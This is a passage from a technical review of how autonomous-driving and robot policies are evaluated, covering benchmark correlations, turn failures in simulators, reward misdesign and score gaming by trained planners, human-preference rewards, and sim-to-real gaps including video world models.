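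The study reports a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven methods, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relation may be even weaker, because the rank correlation for the same seven pairs of figures is −0.14. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

The NAVSIM score did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. Only three of the 28 pairs of methods were in the opposite order on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's developers had already found that their score agreed with closed-loop results better than displacement error does, but they had tested planners given perfect information about their surroundings, whereas the Bosch comparison covers methods that work from sensor data.

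Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, while the collision part reached only 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 per cent on collisions, so this part hardly separated them. The product of the collision, drivable-area and progress parts predicted the order as well as the full formula did.

Two of the three reversed pairs involve SafeDrive, a method designed for fine-grained safety reasoning. It ranked third on NAVSIM, with the best scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to its caution. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, fail to find a gap in traffic, collect penalties for slow driving and run out of time.

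The study's own data give reasons to doubt this explanation. The Bench2Drive scores in the comparison follow the rules that report slow driving separately, so the 0.7 penalty should not have lowered them. SafeDrive also scored 84.3 for progress on NAVSIM, more than Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), the two methods that overtook it. It may still have got stuck in traffic that reacts to it, but the study does not examine its drives. Faster driving also does not always help on Bench2Drive. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), switching one trained model from the median to the highest of the speeds it classified as safe lowered its driving score from 74.3 to 69.5.

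Eight methods are also a small sample. If they had been chosen at random, the usual approximation would put the true correlation between about 0.5 and 0.98. The three weakest methods rank the same on both benchmarks, and the correlation among the other five is only 0.6. Driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model. The methods also differ in their networks, sensors and training data.

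The survey by Yang and colleagues lists both scores for three more methods. Adding them lowers the correlation to about 0.63, largely because EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score of all eleven, 94.9, but a driving score of only 65.0. These three may have been run with different set-ups on the two benchmarks, a mismatch the Bosch team tried to exclude. Even so, a correlation of 0.90 is probably too optimistic for choosing between leading models.

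### A simple turn

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested only right-angle turns at junctions. The team, from Southeast University and the carmaker Chery, selected 269 turns from the three photorealistic simulators: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. A human driver had completed each turn in the original recording. A model failed if it caused a collision, left the road, did not take the turn, stalled, or never reached the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking did not count as a failure.

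The first test of turning used 2,406 NAVSIM scenes in which the driver turned by at least 30 degrees. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far as the driver had and passed the checks on collisions, road edges, direction and traffic lights. Four released models succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of these scenes. In closed loop, under the more lenient rule, the average pass rate on turns was 36 per cent, both for these four models and for the full group of six.

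The table gives each model's score on the first version of NAVSIM and the percentage of turns it passed in each simulator. UniAD's NAVSIM score comes from a version trained for that benchmark.

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
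| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

WA-JEPA had the best result, 68 per cent on HUGSIM, but passed only 9 per cent on AlpaSim, so its HUGSIM score is a poor guide to its ability elsewhere. In about nine out of ten failures, the car hit no other vehicle, and it most often left the road or ran into something beside it.

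To find the cause, Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. Most models had mixed results on 23 to 41 per cent of turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. The failed drives diverged from the successful ones inside the junction, where their heading error grew. The approach did not explain the difference. Ten metres before the junction, four in five drives were within 2 degrees of the successful drives' heading, but two in five of that group still failed.

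The team then changed the heading directly by taking turns a model had passed, rotating the car 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, and letting the model continue. When the rotation was towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and a policy the team had trained failed 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 when the rotation was towards the outside. Rotating the car the other way caused no failures, and moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

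They also tried the reverse on 71 failed turns, rotating each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically 1 or 2 degrees. With this change, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. Small heading errors therefore caused many of these failures. However, the harmful direction differed between models, and the tests cannot show why the models corrected too little.

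NAVSIM rarely reveals this weakness because its plans start at or near positions a human driver reached. In about half of its turn scenes, the car is already turning, and a model can succeed by continuing the motion. At the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight often stays on the road for four seconds and scores almost as well as one that turns. The shifted views in the second version make little difference because the benchmark renders them in advance, so a model never has to deal with the view its own plan produced.

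### Training a model on its own turns

Gao and colleagues also trained a model to turn. They started from the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that is not designed for turns at junctions. They left its vision network unchanged and trained the remaining 5 per cent of its parameters. The released network passed 19 per cent of the AlpaSim turns. Training on logs of human driving raised this to 51 per cent, and further training in closed loop raised it to 76 per cent.

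The closed-loop stage used DAgger, and the expert was software with access to the map. Whenever the policy drifted, this software labelled the new state with a path back to the lane. The pass rate also rose from 11 to 56 per cent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 per cent on HUGSIM, where the policy had not trained. Most of the Odyssey scenes come from drives that also supplied training data, but the team found no measurable advantage on those scenes.

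More than half of the improvement on AlpaSim thus came from ordinary imitation, but states that the policy reached by its own driving also mattered. Without them, the share of turns the final policy passed was 9 points lower on AlpaSim, 14 points lower on Odyssey and 15 points lower on HUGSIM.

Artificial errors were a poor substitute for real ones. The team pushed the car off course near junctions and trained the policy further on data from its return to the route. The policy then completed 23 of 27 turns when pushed in this way, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better than that policy on undisturbed turns in any of the three simulators.

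### How both results can hold

The Bosch correlation depends only on the order of the methods, so it would stay the same if every model's success rate fell to a third of its former value. The LaWanle pass rates measure how well each method drives. A developer could use NAVSIM to discard weak designs and still learn almost nothing about how often the chosen one will leave the road.

The two studies also cover different ranges of scores. The Bosch methods run from 83.4 to 93.5 on NAVSIM and from 46 to 89 on Bench2Drive, and methods that far apart are easier to rank. The four LaWanle models with turn results have closer NAVSIM scores. Garage has the lowest NAVSIM score of the four but the highest average pass rate, 49 per cent, while DrivoR has the highest NAVSIM score and an average pass rate of 35 per cent. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but this fits the weaker agreement among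 the leading methods in the Bosch data.

Bench2Drive also supplies training data from CARLA, so developers can train a method on data from the simulator in which they test it. Gao and colleagues ran released models in three simulators, which were new to most of the models. For five models, the developers had used one of these simulators for training or reported results. Those five passed 64 per cent of turns in the familiar simulator and 36 per cent in the other two.

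Closed-loop scores can hide the same weakness if they average over too much. On HUGSIM's full benchmark, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, although garage passes 51 per cent of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68 per cent.

### Flaws in the simulators

All of these closed-loop results come from simulations, and the simulator may cause some of the failures. HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81 per cent of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them into the car being tested. A replay of the human drive scores 0.88 in scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 in those with them. Traffic in AlpaSim, and in the version of Odyssey that the team used, follows its recorded path without reacting, so a cautious car is often hit from behind. Traffic in DriveE2E also follows recorded paths without reacting.

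The LaWanle rules exclude collisions caused by other vehicles, and too few failures involved another vehicle for scripted traffic to explain most of the result. Rendering flaws are harder to rule out. When Gao and colleagues gave garage real and rendered images from the same points on the human path, it produced only four or five wrong plans out of 182 with either kind. But that check does not cover images from places where the human never drove, which are the images the model receives when the car drifts off that path.

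Some models also had to work with unfamiliar or incomplete camera views. On Odyssey, up to 62 per cent of UniAD's rear view was black. Its 9 per cent pass rate there may reflect the changed cameras as much as its ability to turn. Results also depend on the software that converts plans into steering. When the team replaced Odyssey's version with one like AlpaSim's, their policy passed only 6 of 12 turns it had previously passed.

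General flaws in the images or controls should affect driving on straight roads as well as turns. On Odyssey, four policies (garage, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and the team's own) completed 87 to 91 per cent of straight stretches about as long as a turn, but only 33 to 56 per cent of the turns. UniAD and AutoVLA also struggled on straight roads, so their low scores are weaker evidence of a problem specific to turning.

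The human results in the table do not establish how hard the simulated turns are, because they come from replaying a recorded path, which involves no steering from rendered images. The team plans to have people drive the same turns in all three simulators, under the same rules as the models.

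## When the training objective is not what people want from the machine

Even in a flawless simulator, a driving model can only be as good as the score its developers train it to maximise. The textbook problem comes with a correct, fixed score, but in driving, developers have to design one. Published work contains mistakes at every stage of this design, from the loss for a pedestrian detector to the reward for a whole drive.

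### Perception errors weighted by their effect on the plan

A standard detection loss adds up errors without weighting them by how they would affect the car. Missing a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead adds about as much to the loss as missing a car parked 30 metres behind. Average precision and the nuScenes detection score also depend little on where in the scene a missed object is.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a planner to weight the errors instead. They trained a network on recorded driving to take a map and the boxes around other road users, and to output the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square at each moment of the next four seconds or so. The network runs once with the true boxes, $o^{*}$, and once with the detector's boxes, $\hat o$. Their measure, the planning KL-divergence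 (PKL), adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\hat o)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Suppose the car can only stop or drive on, and the planner gives stopping a probability of 90 per cent when it receives the true boxes. If the detector misses the pedestrian and that probability falls to 10 per cent, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac19\approx1.76$. If it misses the parked car and the probability falls to 89 per cent, the divergence is about 0.0005.

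Philion and colleagues generated scenes in which PKL and the standard measures disagreed, and people sided with PKL 79 per cent of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition about dangerous errors, but not that it predicts driving performance. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) then applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found it only somewhat correlated with average precision. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objected that PKL scores may change drastically with a different planner and that their size is hard to interpret.

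Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such measures predict driving performance. They put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car in CARLA and compared each detector's perception scores with how the car drove. The nuScenes detection score had an absolute correlation of 0.852 with the driving score and 0.907 with the number of collisions. Average precision had correlations of 0.805 and 0.903, and the planner-centred measure had the weakest, at 0.784 and 0.770.

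This was a simpler relative of PKL, the average distance between the paths planned with true objects and with detected objects. It is the same whether an error moves the path 2 metres towards a cyclist or 2 metres away, which may partly explain why it did poorly. The 16 detectors also came from only eight designs and all ran with the same planner, so the small differences in correlation with the driving score could be due to chance.

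Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also uses a measure that doesn't require a planner. The measure applies simple geometric constraints to the boxes, and the paper checks it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

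### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to maximize reward, so a mistake in the reward function directly changes how the car drives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions in 19 publications, ten of them in detail.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. People would prefer the parked car. Yet of the nine reward functions for which the paper could calculate totals, seven scored the crash higher, although one of those was for a racing game. The reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a totally wrecked car. Under that function, a crash after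 500 metres earns an estimated 501 points, while staying parked earns 0.

For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive and $p$ the share of drives that succeed, the break-even point is where

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

One of the two, from 2018, is for crossing an intersection. It deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, deducts 10 for a collision and pays 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns $1-0.2=0.8$. A crash halfway earns $-0.1-10=-10.1$. Waiting until the 20-second limit earns $-1$. The break-even point is therefore

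$$p=\frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+10.1}=0.835,$$

so a car that crashes on one crossing in seven still does better than one that never sets off. A crossing is about 20 metres long, which makes the accepted rate one collision every 0.11 kilometres. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. Discounting each step by 0.99 would raise the figure in this example only to about 0.14 kilometres.

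A practical reason to keep the collision penalty low is that a policy that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Requiring 1,000 kilometres between collisions would take a penalty of about 90,000 in this example, instead of 10. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually during training. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory.

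Thirteen of the 19 publications also used reward functions that scored a way of driving instead of its result. One function penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

Later audits are scarce. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox's manual checks, and considered some of those impractical for a task as complex as driving. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the checking. Its software searches a formal model of the car and its reward for violations of stated rules, such as a rule that other rewards must never make up for a safety penalty. Designers can then correct the reward before training starts.

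Knox's check also works on benchmark scores that serve as rewards, such as NAVSIM's. Standing still at a clear green light scores 0.58 on NAVSIM. A policy that drove perfectly in 60 per cent of such scenes (scoring 1) and hit another vehicle in the other 40 per cent (scoring 0) would average 0.60, which is higher than the score for standing still.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found another gap in the same score. They constructed 42 pairs of paths that were nearly equal in everything the score counts, but one path in each pair ran against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean difference in score was 0.00002. In a real planner, the smaller version of ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning on this score raised it from 0.863 to 0.905 but lowered compliance with the driving direction from 0.980 to 0.967. The gap makes this kind of damage possible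 but not inevitable, since another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures after training on the same score, though it started much lower.

### A higher score and more collisions

A score can include the right terms but apply them to the wrong thing. The Released-to-Real project at Toyota, whose detector tests appear above, also adapted a planner to a new city. Zhu and colleagues further trained SimWAM, a released planner that uses a front camera, on part of a 13-kilometre human drive through a downtown area. They first trained it to imitate the driver, then used reinforcement learning with a version of the NAVSIM score as the reward. This version includes more traffic rules, and they calculated it over each complete planned path.

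The closed-loop test used 90 four-second events, with camera images produced by a generative model. Half were events in which the released planner had failed on the recordings. The table gives the score on recordings and the percentage of events with each outcome.

| Training | Score on recordings | Success | Collision | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
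| Imitation, then reward for the planned path | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, then reward in the generated world | 0.779 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Imitation, then reward for the executed path, with human anchor | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The planner with the best score on recordings drove worst because of how a car uses a plan. The car follows only the first 0.53 seconds before making a new plan, so it never drives most of each path that earned the reward.

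To find the fault, Zhu and colleagues kept the camera images fixed and varied the speed they reported to the planner. The first segment of the released planner's path was 0.18 metres a second faster than the reported speed. The excess was 0.64 after imitation training and 0.70 after training on the planned path. Such an error barely changes the score. When the team made the first segment of the human driver's own path 1 metre a second faster, the path's score changed by less than 0.001 on average. On the road, however, the error can accumulate, because each new plan starts from the speed the last one produced. If nothing counteracted it, an excess of 0.70 would add almost 5 metres a second over seven plans.

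The correction was to reward the path that the car would actually follow. The planner makes a plan, a simple model of the car executes the first segment, and the planner plans again from the resulting position and speed. The camera images still come from the recording, since the car strays little from the human's path in a few seconds. The reward is the score of the executed path, reduced by up to half if the first segment is unsafe or changes speed much more or less than human drivers do. This "human anchor" added little, since training on the executed-path score alone gave 94.4 per cent success. Generating new images to match the car's position gave 93.0 per cent and took 17 seconds of computing per trial drive instead of 0.9.

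The excess speed does not fully explain the collisions. Most of it appeared during imitation, yet collisions rose again after the next stage, when the excess hardly changed. The counts are also small, since the collision rates of 4.4, 7.8 and 12.2 per cent correspond to 4, 7 and 11 events out of 90. When the team repeated the training on NAVSIM data, the reward for the planned path slightly improved closed-loop success, from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent, and the corrected reward reached 90.9. The reversal can therefore happen, but not in every case.

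In their study of scores as targets, Zhu and colleagues tested planners before and after reinforcement learning, using two ways of executing a plan. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along the planned path, smoothing out abrupt requests. In the other, the simulator put the car exactly where the plan said. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score by 0.136 with the controller and lowered it by 0.388 without it. Without the controller, 83 per cent of Qwen-Drive's plans predicted slowing down, but in 196 of 287 scenes every new plan raised the speed set by the previous one. Both sizes of ReCogDrive also scored higher after reinforcement learning with the controller and lower without it, while NoRD improved either way.

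Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe a more general "objective mismatch" between imitating an expert at each moment and driving well over time. They trained a second network to estimate a plan's long-run consequences and used it to choose among corrected plans. With both the corrections and the second network, UniAD's score on HUGSIM rose from 19.4 to 66.4. People still chose how much collisions, speed and lane position should count.

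### Objectives that conflict or depend on the place

Choosing those weights is hard even when everyone agrees on which things matter. Progress, for example, can be measured as the share of the route completed. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50 per cent, but passengers would much rather have the second. How much a passenger loses by getting out early also depends on the purpose of the trip, which the car usually has no data on.

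Obeying the law is also hard to express as a number. Penalties include fines, lost time and prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another, and they differ between regions. One reward function in the audit encourages the car to keep to the right-hand lane when it is free, which matches the law in only some American states. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money, as US transport officials do when they value a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars (the 2020 figure). Even then the weights would have to change over time, for instance with the price of fuel.

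Driving customs can also differ from the law. In the Toyota recordings, the human driver scored 0.835 out of 1 for stopping at stop signs, while the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 0.901. A policy trained to imitate this driver will learn to roll through some stop signs, while one trained with a reward based on the law will learn not to. Neither method measures which behaviour local people want or what the driver behind expects.

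When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a traffic-light term penalizes the correct action. Zhu and colleagues included a separate term for obeying people who direct traffic. They multiply it by the traffic-light term, so a car that correctly follows the officer would still score 0 unless the software suspends the traffic-light term at that moment. Their recording contains only two places with such a person, and all 14 planners they tested scored a perfect 1 on the new term. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about this skill, the lack of which has already led to a recall.

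### Learning the objective from people

Instead of writing the objective down, developers can ask people to judge examples of driving. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out the usual method. Raters see two drives, $A$ and $B$, and choose the better one. A network then learns a reward $R$ that makes their choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

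When the reward for $A$ is 1 higher than for the alternative, 73 per cent of choices favour $A$. Yang and colleagues survey other methods that have no separate reward network and directly train the model to make the preferred path more likely than the rejected one.

The largest public test of agreement with human raters in unusual situations comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), experts scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments. A model's rater feedback score depends on how its plan compares with the rated paths, so a plan can score well without matching what the human driver did. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists scores of 7.84 for SimWAM and 7.856 for a model called FROST-Drive among the ten best published results.

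SimWAM is also the design that failed in 18 per cent of the Toyota events before any further training, though the cameras were different and many of the events were chosen for their difficulty. Like the NAVSIM score, Waymo's ratings apply to a whole path, even though the car would replace that path after a fraction of a second. Driving one metre per second faster for the first 0.53 seconds moves the car about half a metre further, which a rater could easily overlook. Waymo also released ratings only for its validation set. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* had 478 scored frames available and used 120 of them for training.

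Human choices can be arbitrary, too. *DriveCritic* (2025) trained a model that reads images and text to pick the path people had preferred from each pair, especially where staying in the lane conflicts with making progress. *DriveJudge* (2026) re-examined the *DriveCritic* data and found many pairs in which both paths were safe and nearly equivalent, such as creeping forward or staying put. Forcing a choice between them adds noise to training and testing, so *DriveJudge* removed such pairs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive and how the scenario is presented.

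Raters sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) set out to learn separate rewards for fast, aggressive and timid driving in a racing game. Averaging the three rewards might produce a style that nobody wants. On public roads, the car's driving style also affects other road users.

Human drivers also express a judgement when they take over from an automated system. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the six seconds before a takeover as driving to avoid, and learns from the human's driving afterwards as well as from normal automated driving. It does not assume that the human's path was better than the model's plan, because the takeover interrupted that plan before it was complete. A takeover is a response to what the car actually did on the road, but a nervous driver may intervene when nothing was wrong.

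Knox and colleagues see no way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and they propose applying their checks to it. The crash-rate check reveals a weakness in learning rewards from pairwise choices. Suppose raters prefer driving on to standing still in 73 per cent of pairs, and standing still to crashing in 99.9 per cent. The corresponding differences in reward are 1 and about 7, so a car that crashed once for every seven successful trips would score as well as one that stood still. If no rater ever chose the crash, the data would set a minimum for the second difference but no maximum, and its size would depend on details of the training. To learn what risk people accept, developers would have to ask them to compare risks, such as a slower trip against a one-in-a-million chance of a collision.

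## The same test in simulation and in reality

Most of the closed-loop results above come from simulators. Researchers test whether such results hold in the physical world by running paired trials, in which the same policy attempts the same task once in simulation and once in reality. The difference between the two outcomes is called the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. Paired trials might justify choosing between policies in simulation, predicting a policy's real success rate from its simulated one, or accepting a simulated pass without repeating the test on a road. Accepting a pass can require much closer agreement between simulation and reality than choosing a policy does.

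### Where simulators go wrong

An error in the simulated motion or sensor readings changes the policy's next action and every reading after it, so small errors can grow as they do for a cloned policy.

Friction is a simple example. A car that brakes from speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs a distance of at least

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 15 metres a second, that is about 14 metres on a dry road with $\mu=0.8$ and 29 metres on a wet one with $\mu=0.4$. An emergency-braking test can therefore pass or fail because of one number in the simulator. Contact is harder still for a robot hand. The force between a finger and an object changes abruptly when the object slips, and cloth, rope and liquids change shape as the robot moves them.

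Real motors and brakes also respond late. At 15 metres a second, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. Some machines have quirks that the simulator lacks. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) gave a small real car and its simulated copy the same steering commands. The simulated car's turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 to the right. The simulated radius was closer to the real one for right turns, probably because the simulator was calibrated on them.

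Simulated sensors tend to produce less noise than real cameras and lidars, and real lighting varies in ways that lighting in a simulated room does not. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), reports that a network may respond differently to simulated and real images even when they look alike to people. It also reports that two simulators can give different results for the same driving system, and that some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice.

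The behaviour of simulated road users is especially hard to check against reality, because nobody can repeat a real encounter with a different car in it. Replayed traffic does not react to the car being tested, as in several of the driving simulators above, and traffic that follows programmed rules may be more predictable than people.

### Ways to narrow the gap

System identification fits the simulator to the machine. Engineers record the real machine's states $x_t$ while it carries out known commands, run the same commands in simulation, and search for the parameters $\theta$ (such as mass, friction and delay) that make the simulated states $\hat x_t$ match:

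$$\min_\theta \sum_t \lVert x_t-\hat x_t(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

A good match does not prove that the parameters are right. If a simulated car has twice the real mass and twice the real engine force, it accelerates exactly like the real one, so the mistake cannot be detected from recordings of straight-line acceleration. The simulation becomes inaccurate once passengers get in, because their weight reduces the simulated car's acceleration less than the real car's. The steering results show the same problem, since parameters that suit right turns may not suit left turns.

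Domain randomisation changes the training instead. The simulator draws new parameters at random for each practice run, and training looks for the policy with the best average result $J$ over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

Developers who use domain randomisation hope that reality falls within the range of $p$. If the range is too narrow, it may leave reality out. If it is too wide, a policy that cannot tell ice from dry road has to drive everywhere as if there might be ice. Domain randomisation can make a policy more robust, but it does not make a test in the simulator more accurate. It also does little for driving networks that developers train on real recordings.

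Engineers can also build simulated scenes from real data. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a robot's workspace by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, and builds 3D models of the objects from photographs. This makes the images more realistic, but photographs do not record an object's weight or how slippery it is. Other methods use generative models to make simulated images look real. These models sometimes add or remove things, and they do not correct errors in the car's simulated motion.

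### Correlation and rank violations

After all this work, a developer needs to measure how well the simulator agrees with reality. The usual measure starts from several policies. Policy $i$ has a real success rate $p_i$ and a simulated score $y_i$, and the Pearson correlation over all policies is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2\,\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and around 0 when the two sets of numbers are unrelated. According to Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Kadian and colleagues introduced this measure to robotics in 2020 as the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient.

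Simulated success rates can be wrong even when their correlation with real success rates is 1. If three policies succeed on 80, 70 and 40 per cent of real attempts and on 40, 35 and 20 per cent in simulation, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated rate is half the real one. A simulation can also rank the wrong policy first despite a high correlation. Simulated rates of 60, 65 and 20 per cent would have a correlation of 0.94 with the same real rates, but they put the second-best policy first.

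SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests from 2024, added a measure of such mistakes. It covers policies trained only on real robots. Its developers built simulated versions of scenes from real evaluations and tuned them to reduce differences in appearance and control. Their measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks at each policy in turn, finds all the policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in success. It then averages these numbers over the $n$ policies:

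$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|p_i-p_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(p_i<p_j)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the simulator gets the pair's order wrong and 0 otherwise. In the example, the simulator swaps the two best policies, which differ by 10 points, so each contributes 0.1. The third contributes nothing, and the MMRV is $0.2/3=0.067$. Lower values are better. Swapping two nearly equal policies adds little, because the worse one performs almost as well.

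In SIMPLER's own tests of a Google robot, with six policies, four tasks and scenes matched to the real ones, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.941 and the MMRV was 0.049. When Viola compared SIMPLER's scores with real trials from AutoEval, a separate project, the correlation was only 0.450.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, using real robots and three simulation benchmarks. The tests changed the lighting or image quality, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled. Averaged over these kinds of change, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. The correlation varied widely from one kind of change to another. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order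 as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the lighting or image quality changed.

REALM also came closest to reproducing the policies' weaknesses. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and new layouts second, both on the real robots and in REALM. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, so a developer relying on it would have worked on the wrong problem. Training the policies briefly on REALM data before testing them there raised the correlation to 0.88, although the study warns that too much of this training can make a policy fit fixed movements and hide how well it generalises.

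The real-world results in these comparisons are noisy. Each policy attempted each task five times under each kind of change, which gives about 45 attempts per kind of change across nine tasks. With that many attempts, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two policies has a standard error of about 10 points. Some of the real-world rankings of the five policies may therefore be wrong.

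Xiao and colleagues asked whether simulation can rank training methods rather than finished policies. They compared four methods that learn from videos of people, on four tasks. For each method, they trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, and trained another with real demonstrations and tested it in reality. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.89 and an MMRV of 0.06. This supports using the simulator to choose a method, but no policy was tested in both settings.

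### Video models as simulators

Building a simulated kitchen by hand takes months, so several groups now use a generative video model, often called a world model, as the simulator. The model receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements and predicts the images that would follow. The policy responds to the predicted images, and the cycle repeats. No one has to specify a cup's weight or a towel's stiffness, because the model learns from video how such things usually behave.

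In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras at once. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately under familiar conditions. But its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so they would need correcting before they could be used to estimate how often a policy works.

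The team also used the model to study unfamiliar conditions. An image editor changed the first picture, for example by adding a soft toy or replacing the object to be picked up, and a second version of Veo filled in the other camera views. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and real results across these conditions was 0.86. Comparing policies was harder when the object was new, because all of them did badly.

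This method can also look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team reproduced both failures with real props. Such a search can find hazards, but finding none is only weak evidence that the robot is safe, because the episodes lasted only eight seconds and the model still simulates contact and small objects poorly. In one video, a new object appeared spontaneously while the gripper was handling another.

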